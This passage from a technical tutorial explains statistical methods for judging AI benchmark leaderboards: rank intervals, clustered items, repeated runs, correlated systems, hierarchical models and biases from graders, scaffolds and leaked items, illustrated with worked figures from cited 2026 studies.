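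### Rank probabilities and the model confusion matrix

A rank probability matrix looks much like a model confusion matrix, but its rows are AI systems and its columns are leaderboard positions. It starts from real results and needs no priors, whereas the confusion matrix starts from hypotheses and simulated results.

A system's rank probability can be much higher than the posterior weight for its being better, as the earlier example of two systems shows. System A wins 25 of 40 discordant items on a 500-item benchmark. It comes first in about 88% of resamples of 268 items, but the posterior weights are 0.54 for "A is better" and 0.43 for "no difference". The rank probability is higher because the resamples start from A's observed lead and give no separate weight to the possibility that the lead is entirely luck. Two equal systems would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction,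 about 15% of the time.

The rank probability matrix is the better tool for showing how fragile a published order is, since it covers every system at once and accounts for overlap in their results. But it cannot show whether the benchmark was large enough to find the right order. A matrix with its probability spread evenly over many ranks could come from equal systems, or from unequal systems tested on too few items. The noise level also makes the percentages harder to interpret, because they describe rankings on 268 items, which are less stable than rankings on 500.

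An evaluator can still build a confusion matrix for a leaderboard by comparing a few hypotheses that matter instead of every possible order. For example, one hypothesis could be that the top five systems are equal, and another that one of them leads the other four by a given amount. On 500 items, with accuracies near 70% and the typical overlap between systems, a given system would come first 20% of the time if all five were equal. It would come first 39% of the time if it had a true lead of one point over four equal rivals, 62% with a lead of two points, and 92% with four. These figures come from simulations in which the true accuracies are known, so they show what size of lead the benchmark can detect, which resampling the real scores cannot show.

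### Rank intervals with a guarantee

Bootstrap intervals for a system's rank can contain its true rank less often than they should. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested ordinary bootstrap intervals on simulated leaderboards. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% when some were.

Part of the reason is how the researchers define the true rank of tied systems. If ten systems are equal, each has every rank from 1 to 10, and an interval must include all ten ranks to count as correct. An interval that cuts off the most extreme resampled ranks tends to miss some of them. The 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues present them as summaries of the resampled ranks, without a guarantee that they cover the true ranks.

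Neuhof and Benjamini build their intervals from pairwise tests instead. For each system, they count how many others are significantly better and how many significantly worse, after correcting for the number of tests. If three of 20 systems are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, the system's rank lies between 4th and 10th. These intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time with ties and 99.9% without. They are wider than necessary when there are no ties, but they are safer for someone who must defend a claim about a particular system's rank.

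The width of an interval also depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 systems on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranking was almost completely clear when they treated each system's 570,000 results as separate observations. But when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three systems could have been fourth. The wider intervals are right for a user whose own subject is not in the benchmark.

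Some leaderboards rank systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculated rank intervals for such data and let the ranking vary with the prompt. Using about 55,000 human comparisons, they found that the order of five systems changed with prompt length, and that the intervals widened for longer prompts. Their method leaves two systems unordered when the data cannot separate them, so A and B might both rank above C with no order between them. This partial order is more accurate than a numbered list. It also avoids a weakness of tiers, which can group two clearly different systems or put a boundary between two that the data cannot separate.

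### Small sets of items

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five runs per task. Its public leaderboard gives confidence intervals for the scores but does not test whether the differences between systems are significant. Among 26 systems on the leaderboard, 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent systems did not differ significantly. The systems ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Comparing all 325 pairs was more informative, since about 77% of them differed significantly.

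Treating all 52,104 Terminal-Bench runs as independent would make the intervals about half as wide as they should be, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Separating models with neighbouring ranks would require more tasks, not just more runs. The software around a model often changed its score by more than the gap between models a few places apart on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four set-ups.

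Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured whether AI systems can judge research proposals in AI safety. Each of the 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the right answer is the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/92) = 5.2 points,

so a 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. In August 2026 the best system, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

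The top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Baig and colleagues tested 19 systems, whose scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored 59.6% on average and the worst 40.4%. The published range is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so the ranking is little evidence that any of the systems has better judgement than another.

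Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately, which is some further evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The first rise is about 1.6 standard errors if the analysis ignores pairing, so it is suggestive at best. The gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals and are not fully independent.

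In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and found that two newer systems scored near chance and one scored below it. A score would have to fall below about 40% to differ significantly from guessing. With 92 items, the near-chance results cannot show whether judgement had improved, worsened or stayed the same since August.

### The dispute over METR's intervals

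METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon instead of a percentage score. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized the wide confidence intervals around these estimates. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and the critics considered it obviously better.

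The critics attributed the width to a shortage of long tasks. METR's suite had 228 tasks, but only those near a system's 50% point help much in estimating its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that took people less than four minutes, and 94% of those that took between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Adding tasks of those lengths would hardly narrow its interval. The critics recommended tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days. They also complained that METR had not tested systems inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but withdrew the complaint after learning that METR had done so and found no significant difference.

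LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the intervals are wide mainly because of uncertainty about the task suite, and that the differences between systems are generally significant. Error from the suite's difficulty affects every system, so it largely cancels in the difference between two, as in a paired comparison. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that METR cannot tell systems apart. An interval for the difference between two systems would show more clearly than the published chart whether they differ.

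In reply, LawrenceC accepted the complaint about long tasks, saying that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for METR's suite to measure accurately. LawrenceC added that money alone would not solve the problem because long tasks are hard to make. METR had developed one new task set, MirrorCode, with the research group Epoch AI, but it was less representative than hoped, and AI systems seem to have solved part of it before it was finished.

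The problem remained in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which is not METR's work, put the length of task that GPT-6 Astra could do without writing out its reasoning at 7.2 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks used. Items that a system almost always passes can show that its time horizon is long, but setting an upper limit requires items that it often fails.

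## When items, runs and AI systems are not independent

The calculations for two AI systems treated every discordant item as an independent coin toss. Real benchmarks often break this assumption. Several questions may be about the same passage, an evaluator may run each item five times, and two systems may be built from the same network. A model confusion matrix that ignores these links usually makes a benchmark look more decisive than it is.

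### Items from the same source

Suppose a benchmark's items come in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two items in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if they always have the same result. Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect. If 40 discordant items come in eight groups of five and ρ is 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 40 items count as about 20. Here ρ measures how much the wins cluster. When ρ is positive, a system that wins one discordant item about a passage is more likely to win the others about that passage.

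The table shows the effect when the two systems are equally good on average but A's chance of winning varies from group to group. The weights come from the earlier formula, which an analyst who had not noticed the groups would use. Strong evidence again means a Bayes factor of at least 10 over "no difference".

| 40 discordant items, no true difference | Independent items | Eight groups of five, ρ = 0.25 |
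|---|---|---|
| Average weight of "no difference" | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| "No difference" ranks first | 85% | 68% |
| Strong evidence wrongly favours A or B | 0.6% | 5.6% |

Grouping items makes a false winner about twice as common and strong false evidence about nine times as common. An analyst who simulates independent items will get only the rates in the middle column, regardless of how the real items are grouped.

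The correction also changes the favored result in the worked example from "A is better" to "no difference". Halving the 25 to 15 split to 12.5 to 7.5 lowers the weight of "A is better" from 0.54 to 0.43 and raises the weight of "no difference" from 0.43 to 0.50. The weights in the sandbox study, which also assumed independent errors, may be too decisive for the same reason.

### How strongly real items cluster

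GSM-Symbolic turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates variants by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu (2026) measured clustering on this benchmark in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drawing 100 problems for one small AI system and varying only the number of templates they came from.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score |
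|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were calculated as if items were independent, so they stayed about equally wide while the real variation more than tripled. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. With ten variants per template, that gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

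Software tasks from the same repository are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.03. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. But a small ρ can matter when groups are large. With an average of 42 tasks per repository, the formula gives a design effect of about 2.4 for the full benchmark, and the very uneven split of tasks across repositories increases it further.

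At the other extreme, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. With a ρ of about 0.9, its roughly 5,200 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading systems within a point of each other are not statistically separable. The wider intervals alone do not establish this, because a rule that is hard for one system is often hard for the others, and shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison.

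For a comparison of two systems, the relevant ρ is therefore the correlation, across items in the same group, of the difference between the two systems' results. It is often smaller than the same correlation for one system's results. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that ρ fell to about 0.01 after removing the effect of task difficulty.

Clustering can still change paired comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined the nine pairs of adjacently ranked systems in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Four of the observed gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power when the paper treated questions as independent, and six were too small when it grouped the questions by the 14 subjects. Each subject has about 860 questions, so even a within-subject correlation (ρ) of 0.005 would give a design effect above 5.

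Whether this second figure is right depends on the user. If a new version of the benchmark would cover the same subjects in the same proportions, variation between subjects is not a source of chance error. Qiu showed this on MATH-500 by dividing its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when it stayed fixed. Someone choosing a system for work in the same 14 subjects can therefore use the count of four, while someone with a different subject in mind should use the count of six.

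### Simulating whole groups

An analyst can check for clustering by calculating A's share of wins on the discordant items in each group, then shuffling the wins at random across all the discordant items and recalculating the shares. If the real shares vary more than the shuffled ones, the wins are clustered. With only eight groups, this check will miss moderate clustering, so a negative result is only weak evidence against it.

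Resampling whole groups has a similar limit. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data. On SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the typical increase in variation for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Widening the intervals to match this increase restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs of both benchmarks, but it failed for the chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts, which is harder to estimate.

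To correct the confusion matrix, the analyst generates each synthetic data set in two stages, first drawing A's chance of winning for each group and then drawing the items within it. The estimate of ρ sets the spread between groups. The analyst must also include this clustering when computing the evidence; otherwise the matrix accurately describes a faulty analysis, as in the last column of the first table. With both changes, 40 items that count as 20 should behave roughly like 20 independent ones. "No difference" then averages about 0.54 on its own data, and the rate of strong false evidence for A or B drops back to about 1%.

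### Repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same item are another kind of group, as in the Terminal-Bench results. But they can also make a comparison more precise, and Wang shows by how much. If system A passes item i with probability pᵢ and has an average accuracy of p, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first average is item noise, which comes from the choice of items. The second is run noise, the variation between attempts at the same item. A system that always passes 70% of the items and always fails the rest has only item noise, and repeating its runs would be pointless. A system that passes every item 70% of the time has only run noise. With N items and K runs of each,

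standard error = √((item noise + run noise/K)/N).

For a paired comparison, item noise is the variance of pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B) across items. Run noise is the sum of the two systems' run noises, so pairing cannot reduce it. Suppose two similar systems have the same chance u of passing each item, and u follows a beta distribution that puts most items near 0 or 1. Their paired variance is the average of 2u(1 − u). For the distribution that Wang fitted to real results, this equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single system's result, which explains why Wang usually found the paired and single-system standard errors to be about equal.

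On SWE-bench Verified, Wang's table gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points with one run per task, of which item noise alone accounts for 0.22. These figures come from unusually similar systems at different stages of training.

| Runs per task | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 0.87 points |
| 10 | 0.64 points |
| 100 | 0.29 points |
| Unlimited | 0.22 points |

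Reducing 1.9 points to 0.64 with new tasks instead, each run once, would take about 4,460 tasks, compared with 5,000 runs of the existing 500. For a fixed total number of runs, new items are never worse than repeats, because they reduce both item noise and run noise. Repeats make sense when writing an item costs much more than running it, which is usual for software tasks. They help little once run noise divided by K is smaller than item noise. Wang found that in comparisons between unrelated finished systems on MATH-500, the standard error from runs was typically at least twice the standard error from items. If it is exactly twice, the two are equal after four runs per item, and with more runs most of the remaining error comes from the items.

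Whether more runs or more questions would help more depends on the task. NIST found that AI systems averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to check. Results on the table problems were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question. Adding runs would therefore help more with the logic problems, and adding questions would help more with the table problems.

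Lowering the temperature makes a system's answers less random, but it is not a substitute for more runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, with most of it coming from runs at 0.8 and from items at 0.2. Wang did not correct for clustered items, so the item noise figures may be too low for benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

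All the answers in a run can also shift together, for example when an evaluator changes the prompt between runs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small systems that answered estimation questions repeatedly. Within a run, the errors left after subtracting each item's average were almost uncorrelated. But some runs used different prompts, and when the analysis ignored which run an answer came from, the correlation reached 0.65 for one system. Evaluators should therefore record the prompt and settings of each run and treat each run as a group in the simulation.

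### Systems that fail the same items

Developers train on much of the same text, sometimes train one system on another's answers (distillation), and often release several versions of one network. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the passes and fails of 15 systems from nine developers. Pairs of systems had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of four easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Systems from the same developer were only slightly more correlated, at 0.53 and 0.40, so most of the correlation probably comes from items that are easy or hard for all the systems.

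Chen also tested 67 systems on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all 67 failed the same 17. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of systems predicted fewer than half as many shared failures. Some of these failures may come from errors in the answer key or the grading, which would affect every system.

Another measure is how often two systems choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 systems on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two systems were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between systems from the same developer and between more accurate systems, even unrelated ones. Two related Llama systems agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong, and two systems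 from different companies with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.9%.

Correlation between systems makes comparisons on an ordinary leaderboard more precise. If two systems both score 70% on 500 items and their results are independent, they disagree on about 210 items, and the standard error of the difference in their scores is 2.9 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.46, they disagree on about 113 items, and the standard error falls to 2.1 points. Across 40 pairs on an older leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one.

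The same correlation is also a problem when the data are a whole score table and the candidates are measurement models. These models assume that systems' results are independent once their abilities and the item difficulties are known. Versions of one network can break this assumption by sharing weaknesses that other systems lack. If 20 systems form four families of five, and ρ within a family is 0.25 after allowing for ability and difficulty, the table has about as much information on each item as one with ten unrelated systems. An analyst can check for this correlation by fitting the measurement model and looking for correlated residuals within families, and can account for it by simulating whole families.

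### Near-copies that split the weight

Near-copies distort the posterior weights when the candidates are AI systems, as when an analyst is working out which system wrote a text. Suppose the candidates are X and Y, and the text is 1.5 times as probable under X. With equal prior probabilities, X has a posterior weight of 0.60 and Y has 0.40. The analyst then adds Y′, a version of Y that gives every text the same probability as Y does.

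| Candidate | X and Y only | Y′ added, equal priors | Y′ added, diluted priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Y′ | – | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Y or Y′ | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

X still ranks first with equal priors, but the family of Y and Y′ is now more likely than not to have written the text. The text is the same, but the family's prior probability has risen from one half to two thirds. Diluted priors correct this by giving each family a fixed share of the prior probability and dividing it among the members. Here X gets one half, and Y and Y′ get a quarter each.

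Dilution does not fix the confusion matrix. Y can never average more than 0.50 on its own data, however long the text, because Y′ explains them equally well. Merging Y and Y′ into one row and column shows that the family is easy to identify, although its members are impossible to tell apart. If they are kept separate, a reader might wrongly conclude that the text was too short. A milder form of this problem occurred in the fingerprinting study with systems from the same developer.

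Related candidates are rarely exact copies, and there is no agreed rule for how much to dilute the priors of those that are partly similar. A reasonable approach is to group candidates into families before seeing the results and report the weights with and without dilution.

The priors on the five measurement models for a score table also need care, because four of the models give each system a single ability or accuracy and only one gives it two abilities. Equal priors therefore put 80% of the probability on a single scale. To test fairly whether one scale is enough, an analyst should give the two-ability model a prior probability of one half and each of the others one eighth.

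### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model can handle all of these groupings in one calculation. It gives every item, group and system its own effect and estimates how much the effects of each kind vary. A simple version for a benchmark is

log-odds that system i passes item j = abilityᵢ + easinessⱼ + effect of j's group + effect of that group on system i in particular,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The last term matters most for ranking, because the easiness of an item or group affects all systems and largely cancels out. If this term varies little, the groups can almost be ignored when comparing systems. Runs of the same item share the same easiness, so the model does not mistake them for new items.

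Estimates for small groups move towards the overall average, an effect called partial pooling. In the simplest case, the estimate for a group of m items keeps a fraction mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) of the group's observed distance from the average. Suppose a system scores 70% overall but passes all five items about one passage, and ρ is 0.25. The fraction is then 0.625, so the system's estimated accuracy on similar questions about that passage is 89% instead of 100%.

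The UK AI Security Institute has released software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used it on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, a system either passed every run or failed every run, so a statistical model with one success rate for all tasks of the same difficulty fitted badly. The paper instead gave each task its own rate, drawn from a shared distribution. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that a similar extension markedly improved the fit on a mathematics contest and a benchmark for agents, because repeated results varied more than independent attempts with a fixed chance of success would.

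Bowyer and colleagues compared several kinds of interval in simulations with grouped questions, and only those from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. Stability is weaker evidence for a method than correct coverage, because pulling estimates towards an average makes them stable even when the average is a poor guide.

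In its February 2026 statistical report, NIST also favours models of this type but does not require them. It applied them to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks and often obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods gave. NIST warns that the models rely on more assumptions, but says they are reliable when well specified.

The priors in *HiBayES* show why that condition matters. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds, but the prior for the standard deviation between domains had a scale of only 0.1. With thousands of items, the prior has little effect on the estimate for each domain. But two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so the estimate of overall performance depends heavily on the prior.

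Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two systems equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Under this rule, two systems can count as equivalent only because one was tested on too few items. A system with 70% on 50 items has an interval from about 57% to 83%, which contains the whole interval of a system with 75% on 500 items, so the two would count as equivalent despite the five-point gap. A confusion matrix guards against this mistake by showing how often systems with a real five-point gap would produce intervals nested in this way.

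The analyst builds that matrix by generating synthetic results from the hierarchical model, with the same groups, items and runs as the real benchmark, once with equal abilities and once with a gap large enough to matter. The spread between groups is the hardest part to estimate when there are few groups. An evaluator with a dozen repositories should estimate that spread from earlier systems' results where possible, then double it and check whether the leading candidate still ranks first.

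## When no candidate model is correct

A model confusion matrix shows how well a benchmark would separate the candidate models if one of them had produced the data. It has no column for data from any other process. A benchmark can therefore look large enough in the matrix to separate the candidates and still strongly support a wrong one.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe three situations, using terms from the statisticians Bernardo and Smith.

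- In a closed set, one of the candidates is the process that really produced the data, though the analyst does not know which.
- In a complete set, the analyst can describe the real process but leaves it out, for example because it is too slow to compute.
- In an open set, the analyst knows that the real process is missing and cannot write it down.

Posterior weights suit closed sets, which contain the true model, because that model's weight approaches one as data accumulate. If no candidate is true, the weight eventually moves to the candidate closest to the real process, however far away it is. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a candidate's log-likelihood per observation falls short of the real process's.

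When two AI systems are compared, the candidate models may give the wrong probabilities for passes and fails, for instance by ignoring clustered items. Even if they describe the passes and fails correctly, the comparison can be wrong because the grader favours one system. Statistical checks can find wrong probabilities if there are enough data, but they cannot find a biased grader, because the bias can produce exactly the same results as a real advantage.

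### Two wrong candidates and a strong matrix

Suppose an analyst considers only two candidates: A wins 60% of the discordant items in the long run, or A wins 40%. In fact the systems are equally good and the true share is 50%. If A wins k of n discordant items, the first candidate gives the result a probability proportional to 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k), and the second swaps the two numbers. Dividing one by the other gives

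log Bayes factor for 60% over 40% = (2k − n) ln 1.5.

The term 2k − n is A's wins minus its losses, and each net win adds 0.405 to the log Bayes factor. With equal prior probabilities, a weight above 95% requires a Bayes factor above 19, or a log Bayes factor above 2.94. A split of 54 to 46 on 100 discordant items is enough.

If A's true share of wins is 60%, its lead over 100 discordant items averages 20, and the correct candidate's weight averages 0.97. The same holds for the 40% candidate on its own data, so the matrix looks excellent. But if the true share is 50%, the lead averages zero with a standard deviation of 10, and 48% of the time one system or the other leads by at least 8.

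| Discordant items | Average weight of each candidate on its own data | Data sets that give a wrong candidate over 95% when the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 40 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 48% |
| 500 | over 0.999 | 75% |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 82% |

Both columns rise with more data. The lead needed for a 95% weight stays at 8, while the typical accidental lead grows with the square root of n. An evaluator who saw a 54 to 46 split would find an observed weight of 0.96, close to the expected 0.97, and would wrongly conclude that the data were sufficient and the candidate well supported.

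### Overconfident selection

Yang and Zhu (2018) used this coin example in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* to explain why Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology often give a family tree of species a probability close to 100%, even when different assumptions lead to conflicting trees. They calculated that with 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, both wrong candidates have weights between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets.

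The title refers to three ways the weights can behave when two candidates are equally right or equally wrong. In one, the candidates are practically identical and the weights settle at a sensible value. In another, the candidates are distinct and equally wrong, as in the 40/60 example, and one of them, at random, eventually receives nearly all the weight.

Candidates that become indistinguishable at their best-fitting values fall between these extremes. "A is better" and "B is better" are an example if each covers its whole half of the range, the analyst leaves out "no difference", and the true share is 50%. The weight of "A is better" is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of the two gets a weight above 0.95 in about 10% of data sets. This fault is much milder than the one in the 40/60 example, and adding items neither worsens nor fixes it.

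Exact ties between wrong candidates are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Yang and Zhu also compared candidates of 42% and 60% for a fair coin. The 42% candidate is closer to the truth and wins with enough data, but at 1,000 tosses the 60% candidate still gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. Such mistakes remain more common than 1 in 100 until about 11,600 tosses.

One reply is that the analyst is at fault for omitting the right candidate, and that Bayes' rule gave the correct result for the candidates included. Yang and Zhu consider that position legitimate, but they object that a good method should not be so sensitive to its assumptions. Their objection is the stronger argument for benchmarks, because an evaluator can almost never include the exact true process among the candidates.

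Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. One study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one of them a posterior weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, a single version received a weight above 0.99, but that version varied among five of the nine.

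They also derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two regression models. It grows with the distance between the candidates' best predictions, the flexibility the candidates do not share, and the amount by which they underestimate the noise in the data. It does not depend directly on how far either candidate is from the truth. Comparisons among a few widely spaced candidates are therefore especially prone to overconfident results.

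A high diagonal in the matrix is therefore ambiguous. Wide spacing between candidates makes them easy to tell apart when one is true, but it also makes the weights vary greatly from sample to sample when the truth lies between them. If the two candidates were 49% and 51% instead of 40% and 60%, 100 discordant items would rarely push either weight above 0.7. The diagonal would be only about 0.52, correctly indicating that there are too few data to tell the candidates apart.

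Misspecification can also favour complex models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose noise varied from point to point and fitted regression models that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more parameters. Similarly, a measurement model with two abilities might be preferred for a score table because it absorbs an effect it does not describe, such as dependence among related items.

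### Set-ups, graders, answer keys and leaks

An AI agent runs within software, often called a scaffold or harness, that supplies its prompt, tools and the loop in which it works. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. This is a real difference between complete AI systems, but it becomes a bias when a reader treats the scores as a ranking of the trained networks alone.

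Benchmark scores also depend on the service that runs a network. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight networks through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests because of rate limits. These faults were more common with newer networks than with established ones, so a ranking made soon after a release can be biased against the newest entry.

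Graders can err in the same direction on many items. SWE-bench Verified, for example, accepts a software patch if it passes automated tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the automated scores were on average 24 percentage points above the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge.

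The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the figure does not measure the limit of what they could do. It is also weak evidence about newer systems. But the reasons for rejection differed between systems, and such differences do not cancel in a paired comparison. GPT-5, for example, was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic systems.

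Suppose A passes 72% of the tests and B passes 70%, and maintainers would accept half of A's passing patches. A's useful score is then 36%. B reaches the same score if maintainers would accept 51.4% of its passing patches, so an acceptance rate 1.4 points higher than A's would erase A's two-point lead.

Random errors in an answer key do less harm than errors that follow a pattern. If the key is wrong on a random share e of yes-or-no items, a system with true accuracy p scores e + (1 − 2e)p on average. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a two-point gap between systems shrinks to 1.8 points, but the same system stays ahead. Errors that follow a pattern can reverse a ranking. For example, if an AI system wrote the key, another system that makes the same mistakes could outscore a more accurate one.

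Leaked items favour whichever system trained on them. If a system with a true accuracy of 70% has memorized the answers to 10% of the items, it will score 73%. Agents can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original data set or a site that hosts parts of it, so evaluators must keep updating their lists of blocked sites.

### Why more items do not remove a shared bias

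Suppose A and B are equally good, but the grader gives A a two-point advantage. If the systems disagree on 8% of items, A will win 62.5% of those items in the long run. The table uses the three earlier candidates with their uniform priors and assumes each result matches the long-run share exactly.

| Items | Split of discordant items | Weight of "A is better" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 to 15 | 0.54 |
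| 2,500 | 125 to 75 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 250 to 150 | over 0.9999 |

The false conclusion is open to doubt on the short benchmark but appears nearly certain on the long one. The matrix does not reveal the error, because its diagonal also rises with the number of discordant items. The candidate models describe the passes and fails correctly, since A does pass more items, but the error lies in treating a pass as a success.

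Choices of prompt and judge act in the same way. In many benchmarks one AI system, the judge, grades the answers of the others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score into parts. Leaving out the interactions between them, and repeated runs,

variance of the score = item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M,

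where N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings and M the number of judges. Raising N reduces only the first term. The usual interval leaves out the other two, so it narrows around the answer that one particular judge and prompt would give.

Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer, but used AI judges instead of people. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

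The same study calculated how many Elo points a developer would gain on average by entering 27 versions of a system and publishing only the best score. Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess.

| How answers are compared | Gain in the study's sample (median 163 comparisons per system) | Projected gain with 3,464 comparisons per system |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
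| Three AI judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

More comparisons removed most of the random variation in human voting but much less of the variation from using a single judge and prompt. Averaging over judges works only if their errors differ. If all three are biased toward long answers, averaging won't remove that bias.

### Adding the missing candidate

Several statistical methods make the weights less extreme. The table applies them to the 54 to 46 split.

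| Method | Weight of "A wins 60%" |
|---|---|
| Posterior weight with candidates of 40% and 60% | 0.96 |
| Posterior weight after adding "no difference" | 0.39 |
| Bagged posterior weight | 0.77 |
| Stacking weight | 0.70 |

When the set includes a "no difference" candidate, that candidate ranks first with a weight of 0.59. If the systems are equal, adding it reduces the share of data sets in which a wrong candidate gets over 95% of the weight from 48% to about 1%. Adding this candidate is the easiest remedy, and comparisons of two AI systems should normally include it.

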